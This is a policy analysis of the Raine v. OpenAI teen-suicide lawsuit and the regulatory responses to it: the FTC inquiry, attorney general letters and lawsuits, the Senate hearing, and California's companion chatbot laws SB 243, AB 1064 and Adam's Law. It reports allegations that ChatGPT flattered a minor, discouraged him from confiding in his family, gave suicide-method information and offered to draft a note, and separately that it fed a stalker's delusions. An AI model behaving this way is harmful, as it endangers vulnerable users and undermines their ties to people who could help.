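# Policy after the Raine case: the FTC inquiry, California's companion chatbot laws and the GUARD Act

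## The Raine case and the first inquiries by regulators

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student from Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Within a month, state attorneys general, a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency) had questioned chatbot companies. Lawmakers in California and in Congress were working on bills to govern how chatbots interact with children.

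Lawmakers and regulators took some of these steps in response to the Raine lawsuit. They had begun others earlier, after the death of a boy in Florida and after news reports about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

### What the Raines allege and how OpenAI answers

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By his parents' account in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), it became his closest confidant within months, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he was using. Its memory, on by default, carried personal details from one conversation into the next. It wrote in the first person and expressed sympathy. It also flattered users and agreed with them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, and encouraged them to keep writing. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and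 his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a note.

Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI could have known. The company runs software that scores messages for signs of self-harm. The Raines' lawyers count 377 flagged messages, 23 of them scored at over 90% confidence, with the pace rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory also held Adam's age. The system never ended a conversation, though the lawyers point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book. However, the software scored the last image Adam uploaded at zero for self-harm risk, and any rule that relies on automatic detection will have similar misses.

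The lawyers also allege that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that this cut months of planned safety testing to one week.

Besides damages, the parents want a court order. It would make OpenAI:

- verify the age of ChatGPT's users, and obtain parental consent and provide parental controls for minors;
- end conversations automatically when they turn to self-harm or suicide methods, and refuse questions about methods in a way that no rephrasing can get around;
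- tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
- warn users about psychological dependency, and stop marketing to minors without safety disclosures;
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

In its first response, on the day of the filing, OpenAI wrote that it trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines (in the United States, call or text 988), but acknowledged that some safeguards might not activate during longer conversations, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

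OpenAI conceded much less in its formal answer three months later. It told the court that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also pleaded misuse. Its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to treat the output as their only source of truth, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively. It had given the court the transcripts under seal, and by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

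The two accounts partly overlap. The complaint itself quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had felt suicidal since he was about 11. His father does not deny that hotline messages appeared. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), his answers to senators after the hearing, Raine objects that the messages often failed to appear, and that the conversation continued when they did. If both sides are right about the messages, a law that requires only a hotline referral would address little of what the Raines complain about.

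OpenAI reported in a later update that a California court has coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, and plaintiffs' lawyers have told the court they intend to file more.

### Causes older than the lawsuit

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in autumn 2024, almost a year before the Raines went to court. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that year at the age of 14, after long exchanges with characters on the company's service, Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities. In the record of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Garcia describes chatbots that played romantic partners and claimed to be licensed psychotherapists, on an app marketed as safe for children of 12 and over. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's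 output. By September 2025 the court had rejected that argument for the time being, and Garcia's suit had encouraged a second family to sue.

Character.AI and ChatGPT are different kinds of product, and the difference matters for every law discussed later. Character.AI offers companionship through characters made for conversation. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that people use for tasks such as schoolwork, coding and finding recipes, and the Raines thought of it as a study tool. They claim it became a companion even though no one had sold it as one. Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, told reporters that it is unclear whether chatbots provide treatment, advice or companionship. In Fortune (2025) he called this a "gray zone", in which harmless conversations can evolve in various directions.

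A statute that defined companion chatbots by how they are marketed would cover Character.AI but not ChatGPT. A definition based on what a system can do can cover both, but it would also include products that few people would call companions.

In April 2025, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company. In August, Reuters reported on internal documents that allowed Meta's AI characters to hold romantic conversations with children. Senator Amy Klobuchar and colleagues from both parties wrote to Meta that month. These events did not involve Adam Raine, and most of them happened before his name was public.

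### The attorneys general's letters

The states sent their first letter on 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines filed suit, in response to the Meta documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 44 colleagues wrote to about a dozen of the leading AI companies, according to Cryptopolitan's *State AGs warn OpenAI over child safety concerns with ChatGPT* (2025). They objected to chatbots that engage children in romantic or sexual talk and warned that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children.

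A letter like this is not legally binding. An attorney general needs a court order or a settlement to force a change in a product. But the letter puts a company on notice, so if the state later sues under its consumer protection law, the company will find it harder to claim ignorance.

Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, sent the second letter on 5 September, a few days after meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington. It was addressed only to OpenAI's board. This time the Raine case was plainly a cause, as they cited the "heartbreaking death by suicide of one young Californian", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. They called the recent deaths unacceptable. They also wrote that safe deployment was part of OpenAI's charitable mission and "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

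Those two offices could say "enforced" because a nonprofit registered in Delaware, with its headquarters in California, controlled OpenAI's business, and both states have special powers over nonprofits, as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* explained. OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise money more like an ordinary company. Bonta and Jennings had been examining the plan for months, and in their letter they reminded the board that the plan "is subject to review", a phrase that the law firm Kelley Drye quoted in *Too Much Chatter?*. They had leverage that few regulators ever have, because they could ask for safety measures as a condition of a deal that OpenAI badly wanted, without first proving that it had broken any law.

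Bonta soon softened his tone. By 23 September he had spoken with Altman and was "encouraged" by the company's actions since the lawsuit, he said in an interview in Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The review ended on 28 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and the restructuring went ahead. The nonprofit kept control of the new for-profit corporation, and its safety committee kept the power to halt model releases. OpenAI agreed to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

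These commitments are firmer than anything a letter alone could have produced, but they deal mostly with who makes decisions inside OpenAI. They don't specify what ChatGPT must do when a 16-year-old writes about suicide. The two states also gave up their best leverage when they allowed the deal.

A third letter, from 42 attorneys general to OpenAI and other large developers, followed in December 2025. It concerned "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or reinforce a false belief instead of questioning it. The attorneys general asked for independent audits of models and for procedures to tell users when a chatbot has exposed them to harmful output. Their concern now extended to adults as well as children, and the behaviour they described is close to what the Raines call a design defect.

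On 14 October 2026, states moved from letters to lawsuits when the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found large identical passages in the complaints, which the states filed separately but through the same counsel. Many of the accusations resemble those that state attorneys general had settled with Meta in August. California and Delaware, the two states that had negotiated directly with OpenAI, were not among the eight.

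### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The FTC acted on 11 September 2025, sixteen days after the Raines filed suit and five days before the Senate hearing. The trade publication PPC Land dates the orders themselves to 10 September. Before the lawsuit, one of the commissioners, Melissa Holyoak, had called for a market study of companion bots and children's mental health, as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *AI companion bots* (2025).

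The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written reports from companies for a study without suspecting any of them of an offence. The companies had to answer within 45 days of receiving the order, which meant by about the end of October. The three commissioners voted unanimously to send the orders. The FTC named seven recipients: Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Instagram, Instagram's owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company. The list includes makers of both companion products and general-purpose chatbots, and the agency was asking about safety "when acting as companions", regardless of how the products were labelled.

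The commission wanted to know how each company:

- makes money from users' engagement;
- processes what users type and generates the replies;
- develops and approves its characters;
- tests for harm before release and monitors for it afterwards;
- reduces harm, particularly to children, and restricts their use;
- informs users and parents about capabilities, risks, the intended audience and data practices;
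- enforces its own rules, age limits included;
- uses or shares personal information from the conversations.

Several of these questions directly concern the Raines' allegations. The one about testing before release covers the disputed week in May 2024, and the one about engagement covers their theory of why GPT-4o behaved as it did. OpenAI had to answer regardless of the lawsuit's outcome. But the study provides no compensation, and the answers go to the agency, which by law must keep trade secrets confidential.

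The FTC also asked about compliance with its children's privacy rule, which protects children under 13. Adam was 16, so the rule would not have covered him. For teenagers, the agency has to rely on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices.

Commissioner Mark Meador thought the study could lead to enforcement. In a statement that TechYes carried, he said the commission "should not hesitate to act" if later, targeted inquiries showed that a company had broken the law. By that account, at least one more investigation would follow the orders before any case. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke more cautiously, pairing the protection of children with keeping the United States a "global leader" in the industry.

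The FTC set no date for finishing its inquiry, as Lennett observed at the time. In an earlier study, it sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published a staff report in September 2024. Its study of investments in AI developers ran from January 2024 to January 2025. At a similar pace, a report on chatbots would appear between the autumn of 2026 and the middle of 2029.

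### The Senate hearing of 16 September 2025

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, with Dick Durbin of Illinois as the senior Democrat. Five witnesses testified under oath. Three were parents: Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe. Doe's son had begun to harm himself while using Character.AI and was living in a residential treatment centre. She testified that the company had forced her claim into private arbitration, citing a contract that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. The other two witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Hawley had invited company executives, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, but none came.

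Raine's "one request" in *Written Testimony* (2025) was that OpenAI and Altman guarantee to families that ChatGPT is safe or, if they could not, pull GPT-4o from the market that day. Answering senators' questions, he called parental controls the "very minimum", said he would not want a 20-year-old to receive such replies either, and wondered whether young people need AI companionship at all. In his October written answers, he asked Congress to mandate safety testing, impose real penalties and call Altman to testify.

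Raine's firmest position was that ChatGPT should not discuss self-harm with a minor, "period". Such a rule might turn away a teenager who has told nobody else, but Raine answered that these conversations come at the expense of talking to people who could step in. Prinstein wanted something slightly different, a system that responds to the first warning signs by telling the user to talk to a human. A legislator drafting a crisis protocol has to choose between ending the conversation and directing the user to a human, or combine the two.

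The witnesses also differed over whom to protect. Garcia wanted age verification that keeps everyone under 18 off chatbots, and Torney wanted no AI companions for minors. Torney's group had found that three in four teenagers had used an AI companion, while only 37% of parents knew that their children were using AI. Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification before release, and Raine demanded a safe model. Both proposals would help adults too. An age limit would not help Raine's hypothetical 20-year-old, and it depends on the company knowing who is a child. If the complaint is right, the system had Adam's age on record, but this made no difference.

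Durbin promoted his AI LEAD Act, which would let injured people sue AI companies in federal court. Some senators had proposed blocking states from making their own rules, and Torney urged Congress not to do so. Days before the hearing, California's legislature had passed SB 243, a companion chatbot bill introduced before the Raine lawsuit, which was awaiting the governor's decision.

Two days after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley demanded internal documents on chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's announcement, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). In October he introduced the GUARD Act, which took up the call to keep AI companions away from minors.

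## California in 2025: SB 243 signed, AB 1064 vetoed

On 13 October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, and vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064. Both bills predate the Raine lawsuit. State Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, introduced SB 243 on 30 January, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025), when Adam Raine was still alive. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 three weeks later.

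At first, Padilla's main example was the death of Sewell Setzer, whose mother, Megan Garcia, testified for the bill at several hearings. In August, after learning of Adam's death, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the need for safeguards, according to his office's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*.

The Senate first passed SB 243 by 28 votes to 5. According to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), the Assembly approved the final version by 59 to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate agreed the next day by 33 to 3. The lawsuit may have won over some legislators, but the bill had also become milder. The enacted law omits an earlier version's ban on unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive use. It also omits the audits that the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025) still listed among the obligations in July.

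Amendments of 5 September narrowed AB 1064 too. They removed limits on training AI with children's information, dropped whistleblower protections and confined the bill to companion chatbots, according to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). They also added findings that describe the Garcia and Raine cases. SB 243, which became law, mentions no individual case.

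### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition mentions humanlike features and the ability to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions as part of that capability. It exempts:

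- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response.

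The word "capable" extends the law beyond apps sold as friends or partners. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because a system doesn't have to be designed for companionship. Before the bill became law, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that it might even cover a "study buddy" on a learning platform if the bot supports students emotionally and keeps up a dialogue with them.

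Some duties apply whatever the user's age. An operator must say clearly that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Someone who opens ChatGPT knows it is software, so ChatGPT may rarely need this notice. Operators must also tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The crisis protocol is the law's most demanding rule. An operator may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish the details on its website. But the law sets no standard for how reliably the protocol must work, and it doesn't require an operator to end a conversation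 or alert a parent.

For a user whom the operator knows to be a minor, it must also:

- disclose that the user is talking to AI;
- by default, give a reminder at least every three hours of continuing interaction to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

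On its face, the limit on sexual content does not cover written sexual role play in which the chatbot never directly tells the child to do anything, although such conversations were central to the complaints about Character.AI and Meta. The duties to known minors will be short-lived because Adam's Law, which Newsom signed in September 2026, replaces them.

SB 243 does not require operators to find out which users are minors, so a company that avoids learning its users' ages has fewer duties than one that asks.

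From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols for responding to suicidal ideation and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office must post the data online. Padilla's office said the reports would give a fuller picture of how chatbots affect mental health, but a count of referrals is weak evidence of that. The count could rise because more users are in distress or because the software has become better at detecting distress, and it doesn't show whether anyone called the hotline. The law also requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods but gives no guidance on which methods qualify, as the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, pointed out.

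Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. The law contains no civil penalties for the state to seek, so the attorney general would have to use another statute, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices generally.

New York had adopted rules for AI companions earlier in 2025, though Padilla's office called SB 243 the first law of its kind in the country. California's law differed in its focus on safeguards for young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

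### How AB 1064 differed

SB 243 lets a company offer a companion chatbot to a child as long as it follows rules on notices, content and crisis referrals. AB 1064 would have regulated access. An operator could not have made a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six kinds of behaviour. The full text, in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), lists them as:

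- encouraging self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, disordered eating or the use of drugs or alcohol;
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or an appropriate adult;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes above factual accuracy or the child's safety;
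- pursuing engagement at the expense of these safeguards.

AB 1064 defined a companion chatbot more narrowly than SB 243 in one respect. It would have covered only systems that simulated a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all of the following: remembering earlier sessions and preferences to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

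AB 1064 was also stricter about age: from January 2027, a company would have had to treat every user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. Until then, it would have been liable only if it actually knew that the user was a child.

Under AB 1064, the attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation. A harmed child, or a parent acting for the child, could have sued for actual and punitive damages. SB 243 does not mention punitive damages.

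### The veto and the argument about a ban

In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), Newsom called the interactions that AB 1064 addressed "abhorrent". But he argued that the bill's restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He reasoned that teenagers will live with AI and need to learn how to use it safely and judge what it produces. He promised to work with the legislature in 2026 on another bill that would build on SB 243.

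A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had made much the same argument in more detail. It said it could not see how a general-purpose model would comply without shutting out everyone under 18. It argued that an operator could be liable if its chatbot gave ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager with an eating disorder, even if the teenager had never mentioned the disorder. The coalition also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real, if it must not put the child's wishes above accuracy. It said companies would withdraw tutors, translation tools and other products from minors to avoid the risk of lawsuits.

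The phrase "foreseeably capable" supports this worry. It sets no threshold for how often a failure must occur, and a language model's output varies with what users type. A strict court might find that a chatbot that fails once in a million conversations is still capable of failing, and that its maker could foresee this.

On the other hand, the definition would have let companies give minors a version of the chatbot that helped with homework, and even remembered earlier lessons, as long as it didn't ask unprompted questions about their feelings. Making sure that it never did would have been difficult. AB 1064 would probably have pushed cautious companies to bar minors from their main products, at least for a while, but its text does not imply a ban on all chatbots for minors.

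Bauer-Kahan was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided "with Big Tech" over bereaved families (Lima-Strong, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, 2025). Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, also blamed lobbying, and its chief executive, James Steyer, promised to strengthen the bill and return with it in 2026 (Common Sense Media, *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). Neither statement really answered the argument about a ban. The group had come closer three weeks earlier, when it maintained that AB 1064 would keep only chatbots without guardrails from minors and would leave the industry room to innovate (Common Sense Media, *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support*, 2025).

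### Supporters and opponents

Adam's parents supported AB 1064. A week before the veto, they wrote to Newsom, "We believe AB 1064 will help save young lives in our state", in a letter quoted in Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety* (2025). Another 153 parents who had lost children to harms they linked to social media or AI urged him to sign it, as did Attorney General Rob Bonta, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the California Catholic Conference. By late September, nearly 70 organisations supported the bill.

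Garcia welcomed SB 243. She said in *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide or help anyone plan it. The law does not guarantee this, because it requires a protocol for preventing such content but does not specify how well the protocol must work.

Two advocacy groups, Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project, withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before it passed, arguing that negotiators had weakened it. One group objected to later deadlines and to new exemptions for video games and smart speakers. Newsom's office was consulted on these final amendments.

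Industry groups were divided. The CCIA dropped its opposition to SB 243 after the changes and said the bill would protect children without "an overbroad ban on AI products", according to CalMatters, a California news site. The Chamber of Progress, another technology group, also came to accept it as the milder choice. TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, opposed both bills, as did the American Innovators Network. The CCIA had criticized AB 1064's definition as too broad, but it supported SB 243 even though that bill's definition was also broad. It was evidently more concerned about the consequences of being covered than about the breadth of the definition.

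The two authors never treated their bills as alternatives. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's measures and hoped that Newsom would sign both.

### How the bills would apply to the Raines' allegations

Neither bill was in force when Adam died, so any application to the case is hypothetical. The analysis here assumes that both had been law in early 2025 and that the Raines could prove their allegations.

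ChatGPT would probably have met SB 243's definition, because of the memory and sympathetic manner the Raines describe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) gives similar reasons for its view that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini "can also be companion chatbots", and adds that Sam Altman has promoted ChatGPT's companionship features. The law's productivity exemption covers only bots with no other use. OpenAI could point out that Adam came to ChatGPT for schoolwork, but his parents say he soon used it for much more.

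OpenAI would have found it easier to argue that ChatGPT fell outside AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot. ChatGPT clearly had memory and held long personal conversations, but a question about a user's feelings may not count as unprompted when the user has just described being in distress. According to the legislature's analysis, however, the definition included the version of ChatGPT that Adam used.

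Whether OpenAI "knew" that Adam was a minor is harder to settle. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory stored his age. SB 243 does not define knowledge, so a court would have to decide whether a company knows a fact that its software has stored but no employee has read. AB 1064 would have raised the same problem until 2027, when its stricter age rule was due to take effect.

Even if OpenAI did know, SB 243's special duties would still have done little for Adam. He had little need to be told that ChatGPT was AI. The break reminder appears only after three hours of continuing interaction, so he might never have seen it if his sessions were shorter, despite his heavy use.

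The crisis protocol would have mattered more, and it would have applied even if OpenAI didn't know Adam's age. If the law requires only referrals, those that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave him could have satisfied it. But the text makes referral only one part of a protocol for preventing the harmful content itself. The Raines could argue that a chatbot that discussed suicide methods and offered to draft a note had no meaningful protocol of this kind. They also allege that an instruction to "assume best intentions" overrode ChatGPT's safety protocol, ArcaMax reported in April 2026. OpenAI would answer that the law requires it to maintain a protocol, and that a failure doesn't prove it had none.

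That month Maria Raine told a state Senate committee that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide to Adam almost 1,300 times, about six times as often as he had. Some of those mentions may have been attempts to direct him to help. Even if a court counted every mention as a violation, the minimum damages under SB 243 would be about $1.3 million, though the family could recover more by proving a greater actual loss.

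Under AB 1064, referrals would have mattered little. If OpenAI knew Adam's age, the bill would have made it unlawful to offer him GPT-4o if the company could foresee that the chatbot was capable of encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, or validating a user at the expense of safety. The messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged would help to show what the company could foresee. Its acknowledgement in August 2025, after Adam's death, that safeguards might fail in longer conversations would have strengthened a case about later harm. Adam's parents would also have had to prove that the violation caused the harm, and OpenAI denies causing it.

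### Lawsuits since January 2026

SB 243 relies on private suits, so its effect depends on injured users and their lawyers. In December 2026 a mother sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of the chatbot app PolyBuzz, in Los Angeles. According to Focal News' *Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Maker* (2026), she alleges that her nine-year-old daughter downloaded the app through a YouTube advertisement and encountered sexually explicit conversations. She pleads negligence and product liability, and cites violations of "California's new chatbot law", presumably SB 243, since Adam's Law does not take effect until January 2027. The case could test what counts as knowing that a user is a minor, and whether the limits on sexual content apply to written conversations.

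Other plaintiffs have relied on older law. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had fed a stalker's delusions. She is suing for negligence, design defect, failure to warn and unfair competition, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. SB 243 would have been a poor fit because its protocol covers suicide and self-harm, not delusions or threats to other people.

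California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, not over companion chatbots. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

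## California in 2026: Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, eleven months after vetoing AB 1064, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which regulates how companion chatbots interact with users under 18. The law is named after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it together with 12 other bills on children's online safety, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027.

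### From ballot measures to a bill

Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots’ Child Safety* (2025) reported that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan planned to reintroduce her bill after the veto. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, proposed a ballot initiative with similar provisions. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In December 2025 the company proposed a rival initiative that largely repeated SB 243.

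On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure would have required age assurance, yearly risk assessments, independent audits and alerts to parents about signs of self-harm, and the attorney general would have enforced it. CalMatters reported that Common Sense Media gave up a proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk as part of the merger. That ban was close to AB 1064's approach.

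The measure needed 874,641 signatures to reach the November ballot and would have amended the state constitution. Senator Padilla called the merger a breakthrough but objected that a constitutional amendment would be unnecessarily hard to revise. In March a coalition of child safety and civil society groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, argued that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of teenagers. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the coalition wrote. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort.

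Padilla had introduced SB 1119 in February, and Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried a parallel bill, AB 2023. Both bills built on the initiative's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), so the law was partly based on a text that OpenAI had endorsed. All three legislators became authors of SB 1119. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*.

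### How operators find out who is a child

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers ChatGPT. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires operators to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

Operators must first try to determine a user's age through the system that Wicks created in a 2025 law, AB 1043. From 2027, parents who set up a phone or computer for a child can have it send a signal showing only an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Operating systems and app stores must pass the signal to developers, who must treat it as the main evidence of the user's age. If an operator can't determine age this way, it must do so as required by the state's law on addictive social media feeds.

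The signal reveals little about the user, but it depends on the parents. A teenager who borrows an adult's laptop would look like an adult. AB 1043 was written for apps, and Wicks proposed AB 1856 to extend it to websites.

The alternative is to treat every user as a child. This would be unattractive for a general-purpose chatbot because the operator could not lift the default time limits for any user unless it actually knew that the user was an adult.

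An operator can also bar minors altogether. It must then check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it is exempt from the duties described below. Character.AI, which has announced a ban on users under 18, could comply this way. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it would force companies to ban minors. Adam's Law permits such bans but also gives companies a workable way to keep serving minors.

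### What the law requires for children

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risk of four kinds of harm to them: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must document its methods, justify any decision to use only public benchmarks, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. The operator must publish a general description of its protections, but not the assessment itself.

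The crisis protocol must reduce any material risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child, and it must include a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of the following:

- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, unless this risks serious harm to the child;
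- give the child a direct way to connect with 988 or another crisis line.

An operator that notifies a parent must also tell the child. Padilla's office summarised these provisions as requiring notice to a parent, but an operator that offers the crisis line does not have to notify anyone at this stage.

The law also sets defaults that only a parent with a linked account can change. The chatbot may not carry information from one conversation into later ones or send push notifications. A child may use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, counting all of the operator's companion chatbots together.

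The rule on memory is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can return to stored conversations as long as the operator does not use them to build a lasting profile. The text also appears to let operators turn on full memory for them by default if they have effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from using memory to reinforce earlier conversations on risky topics.

Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a long list of conduct towards children. Among other things, a chatbot should not:

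- encourage self-harm, suicidal ideation, disordered eating, the use of drugs or alcohol, or harm to others;
- discourage a child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or an appropriate adult;
- express or simulate romantic interest, or engage in obscene exchanges;
- claim to be human or conscious, or to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support;
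- flatter the child excessively;
- encourage the child to hide their use of it or get around parental controls.

If an operator knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. It must also keep the relevant records for at least as long if it has warned a parent of an imminent threat. These records could be the main evidence if a family later goes to court.

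Operators may not sell children's personal information or use personal information from their chats to target advertising. They may still show labelled advertisements based on a child's age, general location, device, or a product the child showed interest in during the session.

### Audits, penalties and lawsuits

An independent auditor must examine a chatbot by 1 January 2029, or before its public release if that is later, and every two years after that. A modification that increases the risk to children requires another audit before release. The operator sends the attorney general a summary and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Until 2032, companies with gross revenue under $500 million in the previous year are exempt from audits but not from the law's other duties.

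The statute contains two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by January 2027. The timetable and the exemption are the same in both.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Of these prosecutors, only the attorney general can ask for an injunction.

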